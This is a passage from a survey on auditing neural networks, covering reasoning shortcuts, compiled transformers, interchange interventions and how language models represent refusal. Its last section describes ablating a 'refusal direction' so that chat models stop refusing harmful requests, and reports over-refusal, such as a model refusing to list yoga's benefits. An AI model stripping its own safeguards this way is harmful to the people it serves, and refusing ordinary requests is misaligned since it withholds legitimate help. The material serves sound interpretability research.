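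*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the conditions under which such guarantees hold. For DeepProbLog and similar systems, a count of zero shortcuts means that any network with the best possible score has the right concepts, but real networks rarely reach that score exactly. When a network reads each object separately, a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues limits the concept error to roughly the k-th root of the answer error, where k is the number of objects. With two digits and a 1% error in the sums, the root is 10%, and the bound also includes a constant factor. Concepts can therefore be much less accurate than answers even under good conditions.

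A designer can check a task for shortcuts before training a network. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, provide a program that estimates how many shortcuts a task has. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives a method for checking whether any exist. It also shows that looking only for pairs of concepts that could be swapped can miss shortcuts that rotate three or more concepts.

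### Digit sums that are right with every digit wrong

Separate reading fails when the training data leave out too many combinations. In another experiment, Marconato and colleagues used only 16 of the 100 pairs, with both digits even or both odd. The even pairs give four sums:

0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12.

If the network reads a 6 as some digit a, it must read 0 as 6 − a, 4 as 10 − a, 8 as a + 2 and 2 as 8 − a. These are all valid digits when a is between 1 and 6, so there are six ways to get the even sums right. The odd pairs have the same structure, which makes 36 ways in total, 35 of them shortcuts. (The paper counts seven ways for each half, but the equations it prints allow only six.)

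With a = 4, the network reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 2, 4, 6, 4 and 6. Every sum is still right, although the network misreads every digit. Some of the trained networks did use only three digits in this way.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100, first for sums and then for digits. The entropy penalty pushes the network to use all ten digits equally often.

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
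|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| With labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| With entropy penalty | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| With both | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |

The labels for 4 and 9 alone did almost nothing for two of the three systems, though in theory they should have been enough. Reading 4 correctly requires a = 6, which fixes all the other even digits, and reading 9 correctly fixes the other odd ones. The count covers only networks that fit all the training data perfectly, and training often doesn't produce one. With Logic Tensor Networks, for example, the researchers gave the digit labels a weight of only 0.01 because the labels interfered with learning the sums.

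Training on several tasks that share concepts worked much better. The researchers trained networks to add, multiply or do both on three pairs of digits, (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). A network that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 gets all three sums right, but it computes 0 × 2 as 1 × 1 and answers 1 instead of 0. Digit scores were about 0 with addition alone and between 38 and 78 with multiplication alone. With both tasks, they were above 98 for all three systems. However, the added task has to rule out the confusions that the original task allows, and a designer may not know what those are.

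### Results on real driving images

On BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog because it guarantees that the actions obey the rules, given the reported concepts. The F1 scores are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
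| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Someone who chose by action score would pick the network with only the entropy penalty, although its concept score is more than 13 points below the best network's. Adding concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about 3 points.

The networks trained only on actions also varied widely in how well they learned the concepts, even though they chose actions about equally well. Their concept scores had a standard deviation of 6.2 points across runs, against 0.1 for their action scores.

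Shortcuts probably don't explain all the concept errors. An action score of 71 is far from perfect, so these networks meet the formal definition only loosely. Even training on concept labels alone gave a concept score of just 60.3, partly because the labels were poor. In many images, the annotators had marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent.

Later work has not solved the problem on this dataset. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues, revised in August 2026, lists four remedies that researchers have tested on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and the entropy penalty, but none prevented all shortcuts. In the worst case, concept labels would have to cover every combination of concepts, about two million for 21 yes-or-no concepts.

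Recent methods try to use fewer labels. One approach gives the network a few labeled examples of each concept and classifies new images by their similarity to those examples. In theory this can work as well as labeling everything, provided that images of different concepts form separate clusters in the network's activations, but it was among the four approaches that fell short on BDD-OIA. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses just one labeled example per concept. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) instead tie each network output to exactly one statement in the logic, and report far fewer shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks. Digits are a favorable case because each one is easy to isolate and looks different from the others.

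### Making the network report its doubts

If shortcuts can't be removed, the network can at least indicate which concepts are unreliable. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train several concept networks that all choose the right actions, and reward them for disagreeing about concepts. One network may label both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while another labels both "pedestrian". Their averaged prediction is split evenly between these two concepts, but the networks still agree about green lights. A user learns to distrust the pedestrian and red-light concepts without having labeled any images.

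A single network usually can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it gives each concept a separate probability. Suppose there is a pedestrian ahead, and the network gives 0.5 to "pedestrian" and 0.5 to "red light". The logic layer then gives "go" a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the probability that neither is present. Averaging several networks avoids this because each one gives a probability close to 1 that there is a reason to stop.

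In tests on four datasets, including BDD-OIA, the method gave more appropriate confidence in concepts than other ways of estimating uncertainty. It also helped choose which concepts to label, so fewer labels were needed. An ensemble of five to ten networks is usually enough. NeSyDM, a 2026 method by van Krieken and colleagues, needs only one network, which fills in the concepts step by step so that each can depend on the others. According to the overview, its confidence estimates and its concept accuracy in unfamiliar situations are at least as good as the ensemble's.

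An auditor can use this idea by training several networks on the same task and comparing the concepts they assign to each image. If the concepts differ, at least one network is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are right, since the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Reading the rule back with its old names

Rule extraction would not expose the swapped network. It would return "stop if pedestrian or red light", exactly the rule the network was given, and that rule would correctly predict every action from the reported concepts. Towell and Shavlik's method carries the same risk because it assumes that units keep their meaning during training.

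A formal proof can be misleading in the same way. A verifier might prove that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" output is on. If that output detects red lights, the proof doesn't show that the car stops for pedestrians.

The fault lies between the image and the concept, so the auditor has to change the image, for example by showing a pedestrian with no red light, and check which output switches on. Switching the "pedestrian" output on and off and watching the action would not reveal the fault, because the logic layer would still respond exactly as the rule requires. Testing with images requires some whose concepts are known, though far fewer than training on concept labels would.

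Bortolotti and colleagues also measure concept collapse, the share of possible concept values that a network never outputs. The network that read the even and odd digits using only 2, 4 and 6 would score 0.7. A network that only swaps two concepts scores 0, so a low score does not rule out a shortcut. An auditor can easily repair a swap by exchanging the two names, but renaming cannot separate pedestrians from red lights if the network gives both the same label.

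Some systems learn the rules as well as the concepts, which makes the extracted rules even harder to interpret. Suppose the "pedestrian" output is on only when the road is free of pedestrians, and the learned rule is "stop if not pedestrian or if red light". The rule looks dangerous, but the car behaves correctly. According to the overview, training these systems on concept labels can make the concepts accurate without making the rules correct, so an auditor has to check both.

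## Transformers built from known programs, as a test of interpretability methods

The driving networks had outputs with names such as "pedestrian", so an auditor knew which concepts to check. A language model has no such labels. Researchers can propose that certain parts of it carry out a particular rule, but usually nobody knows the right answer, so it is hard to tell a good method from a bad one. One way to test the methods is to build transformers that contain a known rule and see whether the methods find it.

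A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, known as the residual stream. Attention layers copy information from one position to another, and MLP layers process each position separately. The two kinds of layer alternate, and each reads the residual stream and adds its result back. An attention layer usually has several heads, which run in parallel.

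### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language for transformer computations that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. One example program calculates, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
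|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | x | a | c | x |
| Is this letter x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of x so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The third row needs only the letter at each position, so it becomes an MLP layer. The last row averages the third row over several positions, so it becomes an attention layer. Tracr builds the whole transformer in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations.
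2. It works out which values each operation can produce.
3. It translates each operation into an MLP or attention block.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that every operation comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives each variable its own place in the residual stream and stacks the blocks.
6. It converts the result into ordinary weight matrices.

The transformer for this program has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, one records whether the letter is x, and one holds the share. Anyone testing an interpretability method can therefore look up where each step takes place.

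Compiled transformers are unrealistic in that most of their weights and activations are zero. To make them more like trained ones, Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream into fewer numbers. They trained only the compression matrix, with a penalty whenever a layer's output differed from the original's. The letter-counting transformer worked about as well with six numbers as with 14.

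The result was more worrying for a program that sorts numbers by working out each number's target position, then moving it there. After compression, the transformer still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They changed this much even though the training penalized changes to the layers and left most of the weights alone. The compressed version apparently stored the target position as a single number, instead of using a separate slot for each possible position as the original did. The program's steps may well have survived, but a probe or patch built for the old format could have missed one of them.

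### Swapping one step between two runs

An interchange intervention, a form of the activation patching described earlier, tests whether a network uses a given step of a rule. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces one internal value with the corresponding value from another input, the source. If the network uses the step, its output should match what the rule predicts for that replacement.

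Suppose two networks for the rule "permit if (adult and consent) or emergency" are built from the same simple on-off units as the fire alarm.

- **Network A** has a hidden unit with weights of 4 on adult and consent and a threshold of 6, so it fires for "adult and consent". The output unit has weights of 4 on this unit and on emergency, and a threshold of 2.
- **Network B** has two hidden units, "adult or emergency" and "consent or emergency", each with weights of 4 and a threshold of 2. The output unit has a weight of 4 on each and a threshold of 6, so both must be on.

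Both networks obey the rule on all eight inputs. The auditor wants to know whether each network's first hidden unit represents "adult and consent". The base input is an adult without consent, and the source input is an adult with consent. Neither involves an emergency. The rule gives "refuse" for the base, but it should give "permit" if the value of "adult and consent" is taken from the source.

In network A, the hidden unit switches from 0 to 1, the output's sum rises from 0 to 4, and the network outputs "permit". In network B, the first hidden unit was already on, so the swap leaves the sum at 4, below the threshold of 6, and the network still outputs "refuse".

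Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turn this test into a score:

interchange intervention accuracy = (pairs of base and source for which the network and the rule give the same output after the swap) ÷ (all pairs).

Eight inputs make 64 ordered pairs. The last column of the table shows the result when the auditor picks a unit that does not affect the output of a network that obeys the rule.

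| | Network A | Network B | Unit with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs on which the output is right | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | 64 of 64 (100%) | 44 of 64 (69%) | 52 of 64 (81%) |
| Correct when the swap should change the output | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The useless unit scores 81% because the rule predicts a change in only 12 of the 64 pairs. An auditor should report those 12 pairs separately, for the same reason that Bench-Capon needed test cases in which only one condition decided the outcome.

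Fidelity would not distinguish these networks, because it compares only their outputs on ordinary inputs. Interchange interventions test the intermediate steps, and they can put a network into a state that no input produces. But a low score has more than one possible cause. Network B follows a correct form of the rule, "(adult or emergency) and (consent or emergency)", which is logically equivalent to the original, and it fails only the test for a step it doesn't use.

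When every swap gives the predicted output, the rule is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that matching effects alone don't show where in the network a step takes place. To locate the steps, the auditor also needs an alignment, which assigns a separate block of units to each step of the rule and leaves any remaining units unassigned.

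Geiger and colleagues give an example of a network that has the right outputs but fails the test. It computes "p and q" with two hidden values:

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q, h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q.

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1, and it is right on all four input combinations. But h₁, which is supposed to depend only on p, also depends slightly on q. It is 0.5 when both inputs are on and 0.45 when only p is on. With both inputs on, the sum is 1.05. Replacing h₁ in that base with the 0.45 from a source where only p is on lowers the sum to exactly 1, so the network answers "false" although p and q are both true. Six of the 32 swaps fail in this way, for a score of 81.25%. A single training step on one failed swap raised the score to 100% and changed none of the four weights into the hidden values by more than about 0.05.

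Interchange intervention training gives a network the steps of a rule as well as its answers. If the training error reaches zero, the rule is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network.

In larger networks, a step of the program may be spread over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduces distributed alignment search to find such steps. The method looks for directions in the activations (weighted combinations of units) whose values, when swapped between inputs, change the network's output as swapping the step's result would change the program's.

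### Training more natural networks to carry a known circuit

A circuit is the set of parts in a network that produce a particular behavior. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses interchange intervention training to produce 86 small transformers with known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 come from Tracr programs. The other performs indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

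Ordinary interchange intervention training never tests the parts of the network outside the intended circuit, so those parts can do some of the computation while every tested swap still gives the expected output. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swapped values in the outside parts and penalized any change in the output. The outside parts often affected the output in networks trained without this penalty, but swapping them one at a time had almost no effect in networks trained with it.

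The resulting transformers look much more natural than compiled ones. For the letter-counting task, their weights differed from those of an ordinarily trained transformer by 0.16 on one measure, compared with 6.87 for the Tracr version.

The circuits are less certain than the word "known" suggests. Gupta and colleagues replaced all the parts outside the circuit at once with their average activations, which should have made no difference if the circuit alone determined the output. In nine of the 16 transformers used in the main evaluation, accuracy fell below 90%. The letter-counting transformer dropped to 0%, with an answer counted as right if it was within 0.05. They note that replacing so many parts at once can put a network in an unusual state, so this doesn't prove that the circuits are wrong. But it may sometimes be unfair to penalize a method for including a part outside the circuit.

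Circuits found by hand are even less reliable. Earlier evaluations treated a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, as the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues found that some parts of the model outside that circuit affected the output more than some parts inside it. Swapping the first MLP layer, which the original researchers had not studied, changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

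### How the circuit-finding methods scored

Gupta and colleagues tested five automatic methods on the 16 main transformers. ACDC works backward from the output and removes each connection that can be cut with little effect. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while preserving its answers. One version masks parts of the network and another masks connections. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an activation changes. A refined version uses integrated gradients, which combine gradients from several points.

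Each method ranked the connections and was scored on how well its ranking separated true connections from false ones. ACDC did best overall. The middle column gives the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means neither method tends to do better.

| ACDC compared with | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
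| Subnetwork probing, parts | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |

The first two differences are large. Gupta and colleagues also call ACDC substantially better than subnetwork probing on connections, but 0.54 is barely above 0.5, the value for an even match. On a task that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except plain edge attribution patching beat ACDC.

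An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits found by hand, had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good. On the known circuits, which are a more reliable standard, ACDC clearly did better than the version of subnetwork probing that masks parts.

The ranking may still depend on how the benchmark was made. The InterpBench transformers have very small gradients, which could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The gradients may be small because the researchers trained the transformers until every swap gave the correct result. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that scores circuits by how faithfully they represent a model's behavior, found nearly the opposite ranking, with attribution and mask-training methods ahead of the rest. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects worked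 particularly well in a competition based on MIB.

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Each InterpBench transformer performs only one small task, while a language model performs many tasks with the same weights. The benchmark also contains only intact rules, so to learn how often a method would miss a lost rule, an auditor would need a second set of transformers in which further training had damaged a known circuit.

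Some newer work tests the next stage, explaining a circuit once it has been found. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual procedure as splitting a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what they do, and testing those hypotheses. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench to test how well AI agents form the hypotheses. The test has 84 circuits with 163 labeled parts. An agent is given a circuit and asked what each part does, and its answers are checked against the labels. Because the circuits come from many different programs, an agent is less likely to succeed by remembering published explanations.

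### Matching any network to any algorithm

An interchange test depends on the mapping between the network's activations and the steps of the rule. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be as complicated as the experimenter likes, almost any network can be matched perfectly to almost any algorithm for its task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

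1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can implement the rule itself, even if the network does not. It can in effect recover the input, compute the answer the rule requires after the swap, and select activations that produce that answer.

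The assumption fails in Network B. Both of its hidden units are on for an emergency alone and for an adult with consent. "Adult and consent" is false in the first case and true in the second, so no mapping from these units, however complicated, can recover it.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on the indirect object identification task. They tested an algorithm with one inner step, which records the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, untrained models with random weights scored 100%. These models had learned nothing about names, so the mapping must have supplied the step.

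The theorem no longer applies if the mapping is restricted to linear ones, which can only rotate the activations. In the 410-million-weight model, the linear score rose roughly as the model learned the task and approached 100% only at the end of training, as it should in a useful test. But a linear mapping finds a step only if the network stores it as a direction, and there is good evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. An auditor who uses linear mappings may therefore miss a rule that the network implements, but switching to flexible mappings creates the risk of finding rules that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between the two kinds of mapping.

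Kolen raised a similar objection to extracted automata, but here there are practical safeguards. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another. Its score was low, so it had probably memorized the first set. An auditor can hold back names in the same way, and can repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores as well as the trained network, the test gives no evidence that the network learned the rule in training.

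*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear mappings can join unrelated features into something that imitates the step an experimenter is looking for. More flexible mappings raise the risk. In one task, such a mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. When a mapping finds an imitation, the network may still contain the real step in a form the mapping can't reach.

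### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation can fit even a simple mapping. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly on their own. They then interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network. Starting from the algorithm instead also gave multiple explanations. They tested only two of the 56 formulas for "exclusive or" that would fit in the network, and both passed every interchange test. Between them, the two formulas could be placed in the network in 159 ways.

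Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four functions didn't reduce it further. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

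These results may exaggerate the problem for language models. "Exclusive or" has only four inputs (apart from some added noise), so there are few cases on which an explanation could prove wrong. Méloux and colleagues accept that they studied toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why.

Having several explanations may not matter to an auditor who only wants to predict the network's answers on the tested inputs, where the explanations all agree. It matters more if the auditor wants to know what further training could break, because that depends on which parts the network uses. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't show which explanation is right, since very different explanations can be nearly the same size.

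Méloux and colleagues suggest several options for those who want a single explanation. One is a stricter test, in which an explanation must also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. The penalty in InterpBench enforces a similar requirement during training. An auditor can apply the idea to a finished network by swapping values outside the proposed circuit and checking that the answers stay the same. Testing rival versions of the rule also helps. If "(adult and consent) or emergency" and "(adult or emergency) and (consent or emergency)" both pass, the auditor does not yet know which steps the network uses.

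### A patch that works through an unused path

Linear methods such as distributed alignment search often swap a single direction instead of whole units. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a swap can have the predicted effect without affecting the part of the network that normally performs the computation.

Their smallest example copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

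h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃.

Only h₃ carries the signal, because h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is dormant (always 0). Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and the experimenter swaps the component along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally.

1. The base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (5, 0, 5).
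2. Along the chosen direction, h₁ + h₂ is 1 in the base and 5 in the source. The swap has to add 4, and it splits this equally between the two units.
3. The patched activations are (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is the same as if the experimenter had replaced the input with 5. The first two units contribute nothing in normal use, although this result makes them appear to carry the signal.

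Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They swapped information about the order of the two names, which should make the model choose the wrong name. In the table, a shift of 100% eliminates the model's average preference for the right name, and a larger shift reverses it. They also repeated each swap after removing the part of the direction that is disconnected from the output.

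| What they swapped | Shift toward the wrong name | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The whole eighth MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A large effect from one direction in the MLP layer is suspicious when the whole layer has almost none. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also removes most of the effect, even though that part cannot influence anything by itself. The direction in the residual stream passes the same check easily, so the method can find a real step. MLP layers are especially prone to the illusion because at least three-quarters of the dimensions of their hidden activations in this model are disconnected from the output.

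Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that sensible explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in the small example. Rotating its three hidden units gives an equivalent description in which the "illusory" direction is the one that carries the signal. In a real transformer, however, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, so Makelov and colleagues still consider at least some of the directions illusory.

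A swap that works may be good enough for someone who only wants to control a model, but it isn't enough for an audit, because the auditor could report that a rule is present in a layer the model doesn't normally use for it. The check in the table takes little effort and should accompany any claim based on a single direction in an MLP layer.

### Reading programs out of trained transformers

Tracr turns a program into a transformer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) does the reverse, recovering RASP-like programs from small transformers that learned their tasks from examples. The result is often a short, readable program that does the same thing as the transformer. This method is the closest modern counterpart to the rule extraction of the 1990s, but unlike MofN, it doesn't require a network that started from rules.

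The evidence so far comes from small GPT-2-style models trained on formal languages and simple algorithms, and it is strongest for transformers that handle longer inputs than they saw in training. Researchers had already conjectured that a transformer will generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP program can solve the task. A transformer that had learned a collection of special cases might have no short program to recover, much like the email network from which Weiss and colleagues never extracted a usable automaton.

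Other researchers describe single components with rules instead of recovering a whole program, as *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* does for attention layers. An auditor who recovers a program still has to decide whether it matches the given rule, which may use different steps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) studies when two interpretations are equivalent. It uses RASP programs compiled with Tracr and then converted into more realistic transformers.

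## How language models represent refusal and instructions

Developers use example answers, human ratings and sometimes written principles to train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Training doesn't assign the rule to a particular unit, so an auditor can't look up its location as they could in a compiled transformer. But the rule has a condition (the request is harmful) and a conclusion (refuse). An auditor can ask whether the model's activations represent each, and whether the condition leads to the conclusion.

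### Finding a direction

Researchers usually look for a direction that represents a concept, meaning a weighted combination of the numbers in the residual stream that is high when the concept is present. The simplest method is to average the model's activations over each of two sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the researcher uses two harmful and two harmless requests.

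| Request | Activation | Score along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 4) | 5.6 |
| Harmful | (6, 4) | 6.8 |
| Harmless | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Harmless | (3, 0) | 1.8 |

The averages are (5, 4) and (2, 0), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the score of an activation (x, y) is 0.6x + 0.8y. A probe that labels a request harmful when the score is above 3.7, halfway between the two average scores, gets all four right.

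Suppose the rest of the model refuses whenever the first number is above 3.5 and ignores the second. If an experimenter changes (3, 0) to (3, 4), the score rises to 5.0 and the probe labels the request harmful, but the model still answers it. If the experimenter adds the whole difference, (3, 0) becomes (6, 4) and the model refuses. The probe shows that the activations contain information about harmfulness, but the interventions are needed to show which part of that information affects the answer.

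### One direction, then several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They computed the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions at many places inside each model, and kept the direction that best controlled refusal. Removing this direction from the activations sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model asked for three health benefits of yoga refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

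This was strong evidence that one direction can control refusal, but choosing the most effective direction doesn't show that it is the only one. The method also can't distinguish a direction that represents harmfulness, the rule's condition, from one that represents refusal, its conclusion, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and accepted the harmless ones. In the yoga example, the intervention may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may have triggered a refusal that the model then produced a reason for.

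In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by their effect on the output and found several that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They also found cones, which are regions of directions that all control refusal. Two directions at right angles can still influence each other in later layers, so the researchers used a stricter test of independence, and more than one direction passed it.

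Removing the original kind of refusal direction from Gemma 2 9B also lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, from 61.1 to 52.8. The direction therefore affects more than refusal, and an auditor shouldn't assume that its name describes all its effects.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

A chat model receives each request inside a template that ends with a few tokens marking the start of the assistant's turn. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models may stop refusing a request when these tokens are missing. The paper therefore compares activations at the end of the request with those at the end of the template.

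The most informative cases were the models' mistakes, where a request's harmfulness did not match whether the model refused it. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but its activations at the end of the template resembled those for accepted harmless requests. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the first position thus reflected harmfulness, and those at the second reflected whether the model would refuse.

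Zhao and colleagues computed one direction for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, making them nearly perpendicular. Adding either one could make the model refuse, so the researchers designed a test in which the two should have different effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no.

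| Request | Normal answer | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No | No |

In the bomb example, the researchers applied the harmfulness direction in reverse. The cake result alone is ambiguous, because adding the refusal direction might leave the model's judgment unchanged or might just make the word "No" more likely. The bomb result suggests the second explanation. In a discussion under an online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers agree that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing refusal words directly.

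The harmfulness direction also triggers refusals, which matters more for an audit because it suggests that the condition influences the conclusion, as it should if the model implements the rule. But the evidence varies by model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar test, in which pushing along the harm direction reversed 33% of the judgments of a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. In a stricter version that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same strength, it reversed none of Llama-3.1-8B's judgments.

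The summary also reports that a detector based on Qwen2's own harmfulness signal caught 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. In such cases the model could represent a request as harmful and still fail to act on that.

"Harmfulness" may be several concepts. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does. *harmfulness directions in olmo* likewise reports that subcategories of harm don't share one direction, and warns that a probe can score well on data like its training data by detecting words or sentence structure instead of meaning. Before relying on a probe trained on one kind of harm, auditors should therefore test it on other kinds and on harmless requests with similar wording.

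### Control without a boundary

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 types of refusal in three models with about 7 to 9 billion weights. The types ranged from refusing to help with crimes to declining to answer incomplete questions. Most pairs of directions had similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

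The researchers then added each direction to the activations and tested the models on 200 prompts. Half the prompts called for a refusal and half did not, and the unmodified model had handled half of each group correctly. The table gives three of the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Direction added | Refusals where the model should refuse | Refusals where it should answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
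| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| General safety refusals | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Incomplete questions | 92% | 94% | 49% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100% | 97% | 51.5% |

Accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% across all 11 directions and three models. The directions mostly changed how the model refused. One made it stress that it wasn't human, and another made it produce short expressions of confusion.

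In the two-number example, adding (3, 4) raises every request's score by 5, so more requests pass the threshold, but their order stays the same. This kind of control therefore shows an auditor that the model has a way to refuse, but not which requests it normally refuses.

To find the boundary between requests a model refuses and requests it answers, an auditor needs pairs of requests that look alike but differ in whether they are harmful, much like Bench-Capon's dedicated test sets. XSTest, a benchmark described in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), contains such pairs. The paper also reports some evidence that no single direction accounts for wrongful refusals across different tasks, so correcting them on one task may not correct them on others.

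### What the refusal decision depends on

Even if a model represents harmfulness, its refusals could depend on something else. Reblitz-Richardson investigated this with interchange interventions between matched requests that had led the model to opposite moral judgments. The interventions swapped only certain directions, which were computed by comparing moral stories and judgments with neutral text. If a limited swap has half the effect of a full one, its transfer is 0.5.

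| Model | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to moral judgment | Transfer to refusal, harm direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
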